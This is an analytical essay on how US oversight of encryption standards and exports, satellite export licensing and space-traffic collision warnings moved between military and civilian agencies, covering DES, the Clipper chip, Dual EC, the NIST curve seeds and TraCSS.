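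The suspicion about the secret criteria turned out to be wrong. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful attack on ciphers, differential cryptanalysis, and found that DES resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained in 1994 that IBM had known about the attack twenty years earlier, had designed DES to withstand it, and had kept quiet at the NSA's request. Although the secret criteria had made DES stronger, its short key did make it weaker, as the critics had said.

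In 1985 the NSA announced that it would stop endorsing new DES products after 1987. It wanted industry to switch to a classified method under its control, though nobody had publicly found a flaw in DES and about 20 companies sold products that used it. Banks objected that the NSA might control their keys and that they could not use a classified method abroad. The NSA then suggested limiting DES to financial transactions. NIST reaffirmed the standard in 1988 without that limit, which shows that NIST could overrule the NSA when it had firm industry support.

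### The 1984 directive and the Computer Security Act

Meanwhile, President Reagan had given the NSA authority over NIST's work. His September 1984 directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), made the NSA's director "National Manager" for the security of government computers and communications, with the power to "review and approve all standards". NIST could still issue computer security standards, but only with the approval of a steering group that included the Secretaries of State, the Treasury and Defense and the head of the CIA, but not the Commerce Secretary.

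The directive also applied to unclassified information if losing it could harm national security. GAO complained in 1985 that nobody had clearly defined this category. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page by EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the NSA's role, quotes an internal memo in which an NSA official wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive.

In October 1986 John Poindexter, the national security adviser, issued a follow-up, NTISS's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986). The policy's full title mentions only federal systems, so EPIC seems to overstate its reach in describing it as extending the NSA's authority to computers outside the government. But the 1984 directive had already told officials to identify private systems that held sensitive information and encourage their owners to protect them, so companies had some reason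 to worry. Poindexter's successor withdrew the policy in March 1987.

U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988), which Reagan signed in January 1988, reversed much of the directive. It made NIST responsible for standards to protect sensitive unclassified information in federal computers, but excluded classified systems and most military and intelligence ones. NIST had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines only where it found them suitable. The president could reject a standard but could not delegate that power, and had to notify two congressional committees and publish the decision. The act also set up an advisory board, mostly of outsiders, with at least one member from the NSA.

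### The 1989 memorandum

The act did not give NIST any of the NSA's cryptographers, so the two agencies had to agree on how to work together. In late March 1989, the NSA's director, Vice Admiral William Studeman, and NIST's acting director, Raymond Kammer, signed a memorandum of understanding, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (1989) reported.

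Under the memorandum, NIST would request the NSA's help on all matters involving cryptographic algorithms and would accept the NSA's ratings of secure computer systems without checking them. A working group of three people from each agency would review NIST's planned security techniques before the public saw them. If the agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and it could then go through the National Security Council to the president, but NIST could not act until the disagreement was resolved.

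Six weeks later, Socolar (1989) gave a House subcommittee GAO's objections in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*. He thought the appeal procedure could let a president block a standard before NIST issued it, and so avoid giving Congress the notice that the act required. NIST replied that the procedure covered only proposed research projects. Socolar said that even then, the NSA could delay a project that NIST thought worthwhile. He also noted that the memorandum did not legally bind the Commerce Secretary, and that NIST might still exercise firm control.

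In practice, authority over encryption did not move. GAO found that by 1993 neither agency had used the appeal procedure, although they had repeatedly disagreed about a standard for public-key cryptography. Public-key cryptography uses a matched pair of public and private keys, so that strangers can exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. NIST's members of the working group preferred RSA, a widely used method that could both encrypt and sign messages. The NSA instead supplied an algorithm that could only sign them. When NIST published that algorithm as a proposed standard in 1991, most comments from private firms were negative.

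NIST also dropped a plan to help users generate strong DES keys, because the NSA disapproved and withheld its assistance. According to a NIST memorandum, the NSA's chief worry was that the standard would give the private sector better security.

EPIC says that the memorandum "purported to transfer back" to the NSA what Congress had given to NIST. The memorandum's wording supports much of that charge, but it was probably not the main cause of NIST's weakness. NIST had begun work on a public-key standard in 1982 and dropped it at the NSA's request, years before the memorandum. A NIST representative told GAO that the agency lacked the resources to develop and evaluate algorithms by itself. The NSA's security concerns may have been sound, since foreigners could also use any strong public standard, but GAO did not examine whether they were.

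### The Clipper chip

In 1990 the NSA offered NIST a chip that would encrypt phone calls strongly while giving officials a way to listen in. NIST rejected it because the algorithm was classified and would not run in software. In April 1993 President Clinton still directed NIST to write a standard for the device, which the public knew as the Clipper chip.

Each chip had its own key, which the government would split into two parts and store with separate bodies, an arrangement called key escrow. During a call, the chip also sent that call's key, encrypted under the chip's own key. Officials with legal authority to tap the line could collect both parts, reconstruct the chip's key and decrypt the call.

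The administration intended the Clipper chip as a substitute control that would make strong encryption acceptable to the police and the NSA. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around it. A 16-bit checksum was supposed to stop users from sending a false access field, but a user could try random fields until one passed, which took about 65,536 attempts on average. Few private customers bought the chip anyway. They could buy encryption without government access, including from foreign firms.

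### Export controls and the length of keys

Anyone could sell or use encryption of any strength inside the United States, but exports were restricted because encryption was on the State Department's Munitions List. The NSA's technical review determined whether a product belonged on that list or on the Commerce Department's more lenient one, and whether a company could export it. Officials generally classified the detailed criteria, so companies had to infer them from past approvals and refusals.

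In January 1992 the State Department, which ran the munitions list, proposed moving mass-market encryption software to Commerce because it considered the software too widely available to control. Industry groups told GAO that about 16 companies in six foreign countries were selling encryption products. The Defense Department refused the move, saying that Commerce's controls were inadequate. The NSA appealed to an under secretary of state and won.

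As a compromise, the State Department created a quick review in July 1992 for some mass-market software, mainly products with keys of no more than 40 bits. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys and the work of trying them all, so a 56-bit DES key has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many possible values as a 40-bit one.

The table shows how long a machine testing 90 billion keys a second would take to try every key of each of these lengths. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine of about that speed in 1998. On average, a search takes half the time shown.

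| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds | Limit for easy export from 1992 |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9 days | DES |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 425,000 years | Clipper chip |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years | American versions of web browsers in the late 1990s |

The 40-bit limit was already weak against ordinary computers. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations to break a 40-bit key from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days. The 1996 export version of Lotus Notes was an awkward compromise between Lotus's customers and the NSA. It used 64-bit keys but gave the NSA 24 of the bits, leaving the agency only 40 to find.

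### The move to the Commerce list

In 1996 *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, a report by a National Research Council committee that Congress had requested, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It recommended making 56-bit DES products easy to export, relaxing export controls gradually without abolishing them, and helping police and intelligence agencies adapt. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had received security clearances and classified briefings, and they still concluded that the country could debate encryption policy without secret information. This undercut the claim that outsiders could not judge the NSA's case.

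Clinton's order of 15 November 1996 moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce list, giving jurisdiction to the department that industry preferred. Exports did not immediately become much freer. Companies could export 56-bit products for up to two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a successor to escrow in which someone keeps a copy of the key that officials can obtain. The order gave the Justice Department a role in reviewing export licences, and the NSA continued to review products for Commerce, so the security agencies kept much of their influence over the decisions.

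### Source code in the courts

Export law also applied to source code, the text that programmers write. In 1994, Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export a textbook that contained encryption code. The department said that it did not control the book, but that a floppy disk with the same code was a munition. Karn sued and lost in the district court. After the 1996 order, the appeals court sent the case back for reconsideration.

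No appeals court ruling that struck down the licensing system took lasting effect. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and discuss it with other researchers. He sued in 1995, arguing that requiring him to get a licence first violated his freedom of speech. The district court agreed, and in May 1999 an appeals panel did too, by two votes to one. But the full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing, so the case was sent back. In April 2000 another appeals court held, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, that the First Amendment protects source code, but it also sent the case back because of the new rules.

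### The 1998 machine and the rules of January 2000

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine found a DES key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. The machine cost less than $250,000, about one eightieth of what Diffie and Hellman had estimated in 1977. A small company could now afford to read messages encrypted with the government's own standard.

Two months later the administration let companies export 56-bit products without key recovery after a single review. The machine may have contributed to that decision, but the two-year arrangement from 1996 was also about to end, and industry had lobbied against it for years. The machine more clearly affected the debate that followed. The National Research Council had recommended 56 bits in 1996 because that length met most commercial needs. That claim was hard to defend after July 1998, and a policy that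 stopped at 56 bits could no longer satisfy the companies.

On 14 January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export encryption with keys of any length to almost all private customers after a technical review. Companies could also sell retail products to foreign governments. Programmers could post source code openly if they sent the department a copy or its web address. Exporters still had to report many sales and still could not export to countries that the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism.

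The government faced several pressures in 1999. More than half the members of the House were sponsoring a bill to lift most of the controls, Germany had announced that it would leave encryption unrestricted, and the government risked losing the Bernstein case. In return for looser controls, the security agencies got technical reviews and sales reports that showed what was being sold abroad, and the administration proposed $80 million for an FBI centre to help investigators deal with encrypted evidence. The availability of encryption abroad cannot alone explain the timing, since the State Department had accepted that argument eight years earlier.

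### A random number generator that few people trusted

NIST replaced DES much more openly than it had adopted DES. In 1997 it invited designs from anywhere in the world, and it published all 15 candidates for outside experts to attack. In October 2000 it chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard. The NSA advised NIST and later approved the standard for classified information.

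NIST was less careful with Dual EC, a random number generator that the NSA had promoted and that NIST included in a standard in 2006. Programs use random number generators to make keys, so someone who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys, however long they are. Dual EC relied on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. It is easy to multiply a point by a number, which means repeatedly adding it to itself, but impractical to work out a large number from the starting point and the result.

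The standard specified two points, *P* and *Q*. At each step the generator multiplied *Q* by a secret number *s* and released all but 16 bits of one coordinate of the result. It then multiplied *P* by *s* to get the next secret number. If whoever chose the points had picked a number *d* and set *P* = *dQ*, they could recover *sQ* from the output by trying at most 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. Multiplying *sQ* by *d* would then give *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, and so the next secret number and everything that followed.

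Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. They could not show that anyone knew *d*, and NIST kept the generator. In September 2013 newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden about an NSA programme costing $250 million a year. One of its aims was to "influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies" (Bernstein and Lange, 2016, *Failures in NIST's ECC standards*). The reports gave Dual EC as an example. The NSA has never published *d* or admitted to a backdoor. However, Michael Wertheimer, its former research director, wrote in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting the generator once outsiders found the weakness.

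NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC and then removed it from the standard. One of NIST's advisory committees asked outside experts to review how the agency developed cryptographic standards. Their reports, published in July 2014, urged NIST to hire more cryptographers and to make sure it could assess the NSA's advice independently and reject it where necessary. Congress had written much the same principle into the Computer Security Act in 1987, but NIST had too few staff to judge when it should reject the NSA's advice.

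### The elliptic-curve seeds

Dual EC made people suspicious of other standards the NSA had influenced, including the curves that NIST published in 2000 for digital signatures, which software uses to check that websites and messages are genuine. NIST had derived each curve by putting an apparently random number, called a seed, through a function that scrambles its input. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the NSA supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. If the NSA had tried enormous numbers of seeds, it might in principle have picked one that produced a curve only it knew how to break. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, says the suspicion was reasonable because of what the NSA had done with Dual EC.

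The usual story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had made the seeds from a joke sentence such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the wording. Solinas died in 2023. That year Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, offered a bounty for the answer, and in October 2026 a team at Anthropic claimed the bounty. The seeds had come from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock time. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, dates from the early hours of 16 August 1997, Greenwich time.

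In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes rewriting the procedure himself and getting the same seeds. He then calculated how many options the NSA could have had. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and allowing for any of the first 16 suitable candidates after each starting time gives about a billion options, or 2³⁰. In 2017, Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a way to plant a weakness that relied on about 2⁷⁰ options, a trillion times as many.

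The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped the others. Valsorda suspects a bug or a quirk in how the program checked candidates. His calculation already allows generously for deliberate skipping, so the evidence against a backdoor in the choice of seeds is very strong.

The NSA could have settled the question in 2000 by publishing a short program and a list of dates. Valsorda and Anthropic both point out that most specialists trusted the curves anyway, so the secrecy did not make ordinary users less safe, but it did waste time and reduce confidence. In 2005 a European group published alternative curves with seeds taken from the digits of pi and *e*, so that nobody could suspect a hidden choice. Engineers turned to Curve25519 partly for the same reason, and in 2023 NIST approved a version of it for signatures. Robinson (2026)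 writes in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that this kind of doubt "chips away at trust" in the internet's infrastructure. Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over Curve25519, though the industry is preparing to replace both with signatures that can resist quantum computers.

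## Why have some transfers been reversed or stalled?

In November 1996, commercial communications satellites and encryption both moved from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department's export control list. Encryption stayed at Commerce, but Congress sent the satellites back to State in 1999, and most did not return to Commerce until 2014. Another transfer has stalled. In 2018 President Trump told Commerce to take over the Defense Department's job of warning satellite operators about possible collisions, but eight years later Commerce was still running its service as a pilot.

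### How satellites reached the Commerce list

In 1988 the Reagan administration decided to let China launch American-built satellites. *China* (Kan 2003), a Congressional Research Service history of the dispute, explains that this was risky because China had developed its Long March rockets from its long-range missiles, and the same state organisations built both. When the CIA compared 11 categories of technology in rockets and missiles, it found that six were the same, four were similar and only one, the warhead, was unique to missiles.

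After the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, Congress suspended satellite exports to China but let the president waive the ban case by case. Presidents Bush and Clinton issued 13 waivers covering 20 satellite projects. Each satellite also needed an export licence, at first from the State Department. In 1992 the Bush administration moved satellites without certain militarily sensitive features to the Commerce Department's list. The industry wanted the rest moved too, because it expected faster and more predictable decisions from Commerce. Secretary of State Warren Christopher rejected this in October 1995, but Clinton approved it in March 1996.

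The partial move of 1992 left a gap in launch monitoring that few people noticed at the time. The Defense Department sent monitors to Chinese launches only when State had issued the licence, so three Hughes Electronics satellites were launched from China in 1995 and 1996 with no American monitor present.

### What the companies told Chinese engineers

In January 1995 one of those launches failed, destroying the Apstar-2 satellite. Hughes investigated, wrote a report for the insurers, and also gave it to the Chinese launch company. A single licensing officer at Commerce cleared the report without consulting State or Defense, reasoning that the original licence already covered its contents. William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary, told Congress in 1998 that Hughes had done the analysis without Chinese participation. Defense officials then read the documents and found that Hughes had worked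 closely with Chinese engineers for months. They concluded that Hughes had shown them how to correct their calculations of the forces on a rocket in flight.

In February 1996 another Long March rocket exploded, this one carrying a satellite built by Loral. Insurers wanted someone outside China to confirm the cause, so Loral set up a review committee that included Hughes. The committee met in California and Beijing, interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technicians, and produced over 200 pages of data and analysis. It sent China a report before Loral had consulted the State Department. Loral told the U.S. government in May, and maintained that China had already traced the failure to a bad solder joint, "a 'low-tech' matter".

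A later government review was more concerned about the diagnostic method than about the joint. Chinese engineers had watched Western specialists diagnose a failure, and could apply the same method to every rocket and missile they made. Analysts disagreed about how much this mattered. An Air Force intelligence centre and the Pentagon's technology security office judged in 1997 that the companies had harmed national security, while the CIA's analysis at the time found no "proliferation concerns".

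### The reversal

In April 1998 *The New York Times* reported that the Justice Department was investigating both companies. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Impacts to U.S. National Security of Advanced Satellite Technology Exports* cites this press coverage as the reason for the committee's inquiry. The coverage was especially damaging because Clinton had approved another Loral satellite for China that February, after the Justice Department warned that doing so could hurt a prosecution. Loral's chairman was also a leading donor to the Democratic Party. The Justice Department's campaign finance investigators later found no evidence that the donations had influenced Clinton.

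In May the House voted 364 to 54 to ban satellite exports to China. In June it voted 409 to 10 to set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican. In September House and Senate negotiators dropped the ban but agreed to use the defence authorisation act for 1999 to return licensing to the State Department. Section 1513 put satellites back on the Munitions List from 15 March 1999. Section 1514 required a separate licence for any investigation of a failed launch, an intelligence review of licence applications, and notice to Congress of licences issued. It exempted launches by NATO members and other major allies.

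Clinton signed the act on 17 October 1998 but said he "strongly opposed" the change. His staff reportedly drafted an order to keep a role for Commerce, and the chairmen of six congressional committees warned him not to defy the law. Under the plan that State sent Congress the following January, Commerce could comment on licences but could not appeal if Defense vetoed them. Although State is a civilian department, the Defense Department gained the most from the transfer.

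Congress had passed the law before the Cox Committee finished its work. The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously approved a classified report on 30 December 1998, and published a declassified version in May 1999. They found that:

- Hughes had illegally recommended improvements to the rocket's nose cone in 1993 and 1995;
- Loral and Hughes had helped China improve the guidance system of the failed 1996 rocket, and had "deliberately acted without the legally required license";
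- the companies' advice had made Chinese rockets more reliable and would be useful for future missiles.

The committee cleared Motorola of the charge that it had helped China design a device for releasing several satellites. Critics had feared that China could adapt the device to release several warheads. Loral and Hughes denied breaking the law. The Justice Department closed its criminal investigations without charges, but the companies settled civil cases with the State Department. Loral agreed to pay $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million in 2003. Both totals included money the companies would spend on their own compliance.

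All the conduct that the committee condemned took place before November 1996, so the final transfer to Commerce cannot have caused it. When Clinton moved the remaining satellites, the government specified that State would license any analysis of a failed launch. Soon afterwards, the Defense Department began to require monitors at Commerce-licensed launches. The administration had therefore closed the two most obvious gaps nearly two years before Congress acted. The partial move of 1992 is easier to blame. One example is the 1995 Hughes report. Another is a 1994 study of a Chinese motor, for which Lockheed Martin's predecessor had obtained a Commerce licence and over which Lockheed Martin later paid a settlement.

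Advocates of the transfer had defended it mainly as good for trade. When the scandal broke, they had little evidence that security would not suffer, because nobody had monitored the launches that raised the question. With GPS, by contrast, Clinton could cite the Pentagon's recommendation.

### The case for putting State back in charge

There was a serious argument for the reversal. The conservative Heritage Foundation argued in 2001 that State's licensing, together with Defense's monitoring and its approval of each company's plan for guarding technology, ensured that someone weighed commercial gain against security in every deal. A company whose satellite has just blown up wants the next launch to succeed, and helping the launcher is the easiest way to achieve that. Al Coates, a former Air Force officer who had monitored launches in China, said that even with monitors present, Hughes employees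 cared most about a successful launch and often talked carelessly. Commerce exists partly to promote exports, so it may not be the best body to restrain them.

Defenders also pointed out that State had to notify Congress of large sales on the Munitions List, and that Congress had at least 30 days to block a sale to China by passing a joint resolution. They answered the complaint about delay by citing a 2001 study by GAO, Congress's auditors, which found that State and Commerce took similar amounts of time to review licences.

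This is a good case for having the Defense Department review launches in China, but a much weaker one for treating every commercial satellite as a weapon, including those that friendly countries buy and launch from Florida.

It is hard to say how much the change improved security. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that China had put American technology into its deployed missiles, and thought that help from other foreign countries was probably more important. But it concluded that information passed on during some launches enabled China to improve its present and future missiles. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said that any transfers had improved the missiles "only incrementally". China reported 27 successful launches in a row between October 1996 and the end of 2002. If American advice contributed to that record, China already had the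 advice by 1999, and the new law could only prevent more of it.

### What the reversal cost

The Satellite Industry Association, a trade group, told members of Congress in February 2001 that American firms' share of orders for large communications satellites, compared with European rivals, had fallen from 76 per cent in 1997 to 45 per cent in 2000. It estimated that California had lost $1.2 billion in potential revenue and more than 1,000 jobs. In 2002 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also argued that returning communications satellites to the Commerce Department would repair much of the damage.

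Critics answered that the market itself had collapsed. Commercial launches worldwide fell from 35 in 2000 to 16 in 2001, and Boeing reported overcapacity in the industry. That does not explain the association's figures, which stop in 2000. Total orders rose from about 25 to about 29, while American orders fell from 19 (76 per cent) to 13 (45 per cent).

The figures have other problems. A few more or fewer orders would change the percentages a lot, and 1997 was the American industry's best year. State regained control only in March 1999, so the association's comparison includes more than a year of licensing by Commerce. One of the best-known lost sales also dates from that period. In February 1999 the Clinton administration refused to let Hughes export a $450 million satellite system to a consortium with Chinese military investors. State and Defense had objected to the export, while Commerce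 supported it. The buyers dropped Hughes in April.

Individual cases do show harm from State's handling. Loral had planned to launch its Chinasat-8 satellite in May 1999, but in January 2001 State returned the licence application without approving or refusing it. The trade paper *Space News* accused the department of punishing Loral for an offence that no court had established. Similar average review times can hide a few cases like this, and a buyer choosing between an American and a European satellite may well care more about the worst case than the average.

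China had other suppliers. In October 2001 the French company Alcatel agreed to provide parts for a new Chinese satellite. The American rules did help end China's business of launching satellites for foreign customers, which fell from four commercial launches in 1998 to one in 1999 and none from 2000 to 2002. But from September 2001, American sanctions over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan would have stopped most exports whichever department issued the licences.

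### Back to Commerce, with exceptions

Clinton moved satellite export licensing to the Commerce Department on his own authority, but Congress moved it back to the State Department by statute, so no later president could undo the change alone. In 2001, Representatives Howard Berman, a Democrat, and Dana Rohrabacher, a Republican, tried to return licensing of most satellites to Commerce. The House International Relations Committee agreed, but the Armed Services Committee struck the provision, and the House never voted on the bill.

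Congress restored the president's power to move satellites off the Munitions List only after the Defense and State Departments had studied the risks and reported, in 2012, that most commercial communications satellites could safely leave it. The law that restored this power, the defence authorisation act for 2013, barred exporting the satellites to China and a few other countries. Commerce and State published new rules in May 2014, and most took effect that November.

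State kept control over the most sensitive satellites and over the help American companies give in fitting a satellite to a rocket or finding out why a launch failed. The table shows how close this came to the arrangement Congress had abolished.

| Period | Who licensed commercial communications satellites | Who licensed help after a failed launch | Safeguard for launches in China |
|---|---|---|---|
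| 1992 to late 1996 | State or Commerce, depending on the satellite's features | Contested; Commerce cleared the Hughes report alone | Defense monitors, but only under State licences |
| Late 1996 to March 1999 | Commerce | State | Defense monitors under both departments' licences |
| March 1999 to 2014 | State | State | Defense monitors and an intelligence review |
| Since 2014 | Commerce, for most | State | A ban on exports to China |

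### How collision warnings work

The Defense Department tracks satellites and debris with radars and telescopes. It has long published their positions on Space-Track.org, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Senate Appropriators Retain Funding for NOAA's TraCSS Space Traffic System*. Its warning service predicts which objects will pass close together over the coming days and alerts the operators, who decide whether to move their satellites.

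A satellite operator needs to know how accurate the predicted positions are as well as how close the objects will come. If the error is the same in every direction across the path of the encounter, the chance of a collision is roughly (R²/2σ²) × e^(−d²/2σ²), where *d* is the predicted miss distance, *R* is the combined radius of the two objects, and σ is the typical error. For two satellites with a combined radius of 20 metres and a predicted miss distance of 500 metres, a typical error of 500 metres gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000. Many operators would move, since they commonly act at around 1 in 10,000. With an error of 100 metres, the chance falls to about 1 in 13 million, and they can save the fuel.

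The military restricts access to its precise position data and error estimates. According to 林 (2026), *美軍准 SpaceX 獲敏感衛星數據 引發太空交通壟斷疑慮*, a Taiwanese summary of reporting by *The Guardian*, it does so because the data might reveal how well the United States can watch other countries' satellites. Whoever issues the warnings therefore depends on the Defense Department for the best data.

### The 2018 directive and the search for a host

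Trump signed Space Policy Directive 3 in June 2018. It told Commerce to take over providing safety data and services to the public, while the Defense Department would keep the authoritative catalogue of objects in space, according to Ex Terra JSC's *TraCSS Expands CRADA Efforts with SpaceX*. The Defense Department had good reason to agree, because the change would free it to watch for threats from adversaries. Encryption had been harder to move, partly because the NSA wanted to keep its influence.

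Some in Congress doubted that Commerce was the right choice. The National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body that advises on how government works, concluded in 2020 that Commerce was a better host than NASA or the Federal Aviation Administration. Even so, the department's Office of Space Commerce did not get the money to speed up the work until the 2023 budget, five years after the directive, according to ISS Tracker's *A rapid deployment of a space traffic management platform*.

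The office then moved quickly to build the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS). In October 2024 the Space Force and U.S. Space Command announced that they would transfer their public safety services to Commerce in phases, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Data Deal Links Stargaze to U.S. Space Tracking Catalog* (2026). TraCSS sends collision alerts to its users. It also openly shares a catalogue of unclassified objects, accurate positions without the error estimates, and notices of the riskier close approaches, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Overview Presentation May 2026* (2026). The office planned a full release for January 2026, according to its *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User*.

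### Money and staff

In 2025 the second Trump administration proposed to end TraCSS, the programme that the first had ordered. The office running it had a budget of $65 million in 2024, most of it for TraCSS. For 2026 the White House requested $10 million for the office and nothing for TraCSS, according to SpaceNews' *Commerce Department budget proposal revives concerns about TraCSS*. Also in 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body led by Elon Musk, dismissed dozens of TraCSS staff, according to Democracy Now!'s *Las fuerzas armadas de EE.UU. otorgan a SpaceX acceso a los datos* (2026).

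Industry groups lobbied to save the system. Breaking Defense's *Industry lobbies to protect Commerce space office at risk of cuts* (2025) quotes their letter to Congress, in which they argued that military satellites also depend on safe orbits. Breaking Defense's *Appropriators restore funding for Commerce's TraCSS spacewatch effort* (2025) reported that spending committees in both chambers restored the money, with the Senate's committee proposing $60 million.

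The dispute resumed the following spring. The administration asked for $11 million for 2027 and proposed halting work on TraCSS while it designed a "new operating and financial structure" that might include user fees, according to ISS Tracker's *Commerce Department budget proposal would halt work on TraCSS*. Trump had made fees possible in December 2025 by removing the words "free of direct user fees" from the 2018 directive. ISS Tracker's *Office of Space Commerce weighing options for TraCSS user fees* reported that officials had not decided whether to charge them.

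Fees would make the service less dependent on Congress's annual budget, but they might drive away universities and small operators, whose satellites would endanger others if their owners got no warnings.

The House's spending bill for 2027 again restored the funding. According to ISS Tracker's *House bill restores funding for TraCSS*, it also kept the office inside the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, although Trump had ordered in August 2025 that it move to the Commerce Secretary's office. So the White House and the House disagreed about both the programme's budget and its place in the department.

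TraCSS nevertheless kept gaining users, from 17 pilot organisations in February 2026 to 35 in April and 87 in October. By October they operated more than 11,380 satellites, and 12 foreign governments had accounts, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Traffic Coordination System for Space*. The satellite total is weak evidence of wide adoption, because one user, SpaceX, has about 11,000 satellites in its Starlink network alone.

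The January release date passed without a full release. In May the office said it would publish a new schedule only after dealing with known risks in the system. In August, *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* (Jewett, 2026) attributed the continuing delay to uncertainty about funding. In October 2026 the office still said it was "developing" TraCSS. Almost nobody in this dispute wanted the Defense Department to keep the job, but that agreement did not secure funding for a replacement.

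### Who gets the military's data

In September 2026 Breaking Defense reported that SpaceX had agreed to share observations from Stargaze, its tracking system, with the military in return for data from the high-accuracy catalogue. Stargaze uses the star trackers on Starlink satellites, which are small cameras that satellites need to work out which way they are pointing. SpaceX already offers other operators free collision screening.

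A Space Force spokesperson told Breaking Defense that several companies had such exchanges, that none of the data was classified, and that it was only part of what Commerce received for TraCSS. An unnamed official added that SpaceX could not use the data for commercial benefit. The agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check either statement. Competitors feared that the agreement would improve Stargaze at their expense, but had no evidence that it had. Cole Donovan, who used to work on TraCSS, compared the deal to letting one trucking company control all the traffic lights.

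Commerce has begun to look for data outside the military. In September 2025, it and the Space Force jointly bought access to the catalogue of LeoLabs, a commercial tracking company (LeoLabs, 2025). The Defense Department does not own this source, but the two departments share the contract, and Commerce still has no comparable sensors of its own.

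## Which conditions explain when oversight moved?

An agency's willingness to give up a function is a poor guide to how soon the function moves. The Defense Department has been trying to hand over satellite collision warnings since 2018 and still provides them. In 1946 the Army lost the entire atomic bomb project about fifteen months after President Truman first asked Congress to act, although General Groves disliked the terms.

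Seven conditions might explain when oversight moved. Four are the usual ones: commercial maturity, availability elsewhere, a substitute control, and verification capacity. The cases suggest three more: a civilian agency with the money and staff to take over, military needs that the armed forces can meet separately, and a fall in the threat officials perceive.

### Seven conditions in six cases

The table marks each condition as it stood when the move took effect or, for space traffic, as it stands now. The marks are judgements, and some could reasonably be a step higher or lower. Satellites have two rows because their oversight moved to the Commerce Department twice.

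| Case | Commercial maturity | Availability elsewhere | Substitute control | Verification capacity | Civilian agency with money and staff | Separable military needs | Fall in perceived threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet backbone, 1995 | Yes: rival carriers | Yes: open protocols, networks abroad | Partly: the military could close its gateways | No: nobody needed it | Yes: National Science Foundation | Yes: MILNET | Partly: Cold War over, but few had feared the network |
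| GPS, 2000 | Partly: receivers, not satellites | Yes: correction services, GLONASS | Yes: regional jamming | Partly: Pentagon tested its jamming, not users | Partly: Transportation ran corrections only | Partly: troops still used the civilian code | Yes: analysts expected little harm |
| Atomic energy, 1947 | No: first full-scale power station in 1957 | No: American monopoly | No: the broad controls stayed | Partly: at home, not abroad | Yes: took over the Army's plants and staff | No: the commission made the bombs | Partly: war over, Soviet fears rising |
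| Encryption exports, 1996 to 2000 | Yes: many sellers | Yes: foreign products | Partly: reviews and sales reports | Partly: the NSA could test products, Commerce leaned on it | Partly: Commerce licensed, with NSA help | No: the NSA wanted to read foreign messages | Partly: Cold War over, police worried |
| Satellites, 1996 | Yes: established industry | Yes: European makers | Partly: State kept advice on failed launches | No: three recent launches had no monitor | Partly: one officer had cleared a failure report alone | Partly: launch advice could help missiles | Partly: Soviet Union gone, China a worry |
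| Satellites, 2014 | Yes: established industry | Yes: European makers | Yes: ban on exports to China | Partly: Defense and State studied the risks | Yes: Commerce's licensing office | Yes: State kept the sensitive satellites | No: China still a worry |
| Space traffic, since 2018 | Partly: private trackers, no agreed replacement | Partly: the military's data is still the best | Yes: public data omits error estimates | No: Commerce lacks comparable sensors | Partly: Congress pays, the White House proposes cuts | Yes: the military keeps its own catalogue | No: the Space Force wants time to watch rivals |

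In six of the seven columns, at least one move that went ahead is marked "no", so none of those six conditions was strictly necessary. In the seventh column, for a civilian agency, the weakest mark is "partly".

### How long each move took

The years below run from the first official act that began the move to the date when the new arrangement took effect.

| Case | First formal step | Completion | Years | What set the final date |
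|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet backbone | 1983: the Defense Department moves its sites to MILNET | 30 April 1995 | 12 | Regional networks finished changing carriers, six months after the deadline |
| GPS | 28 March 1996: presidential directive | 1 May 2000 | 4.1 | The Pentagon's successful test of regional jamming |
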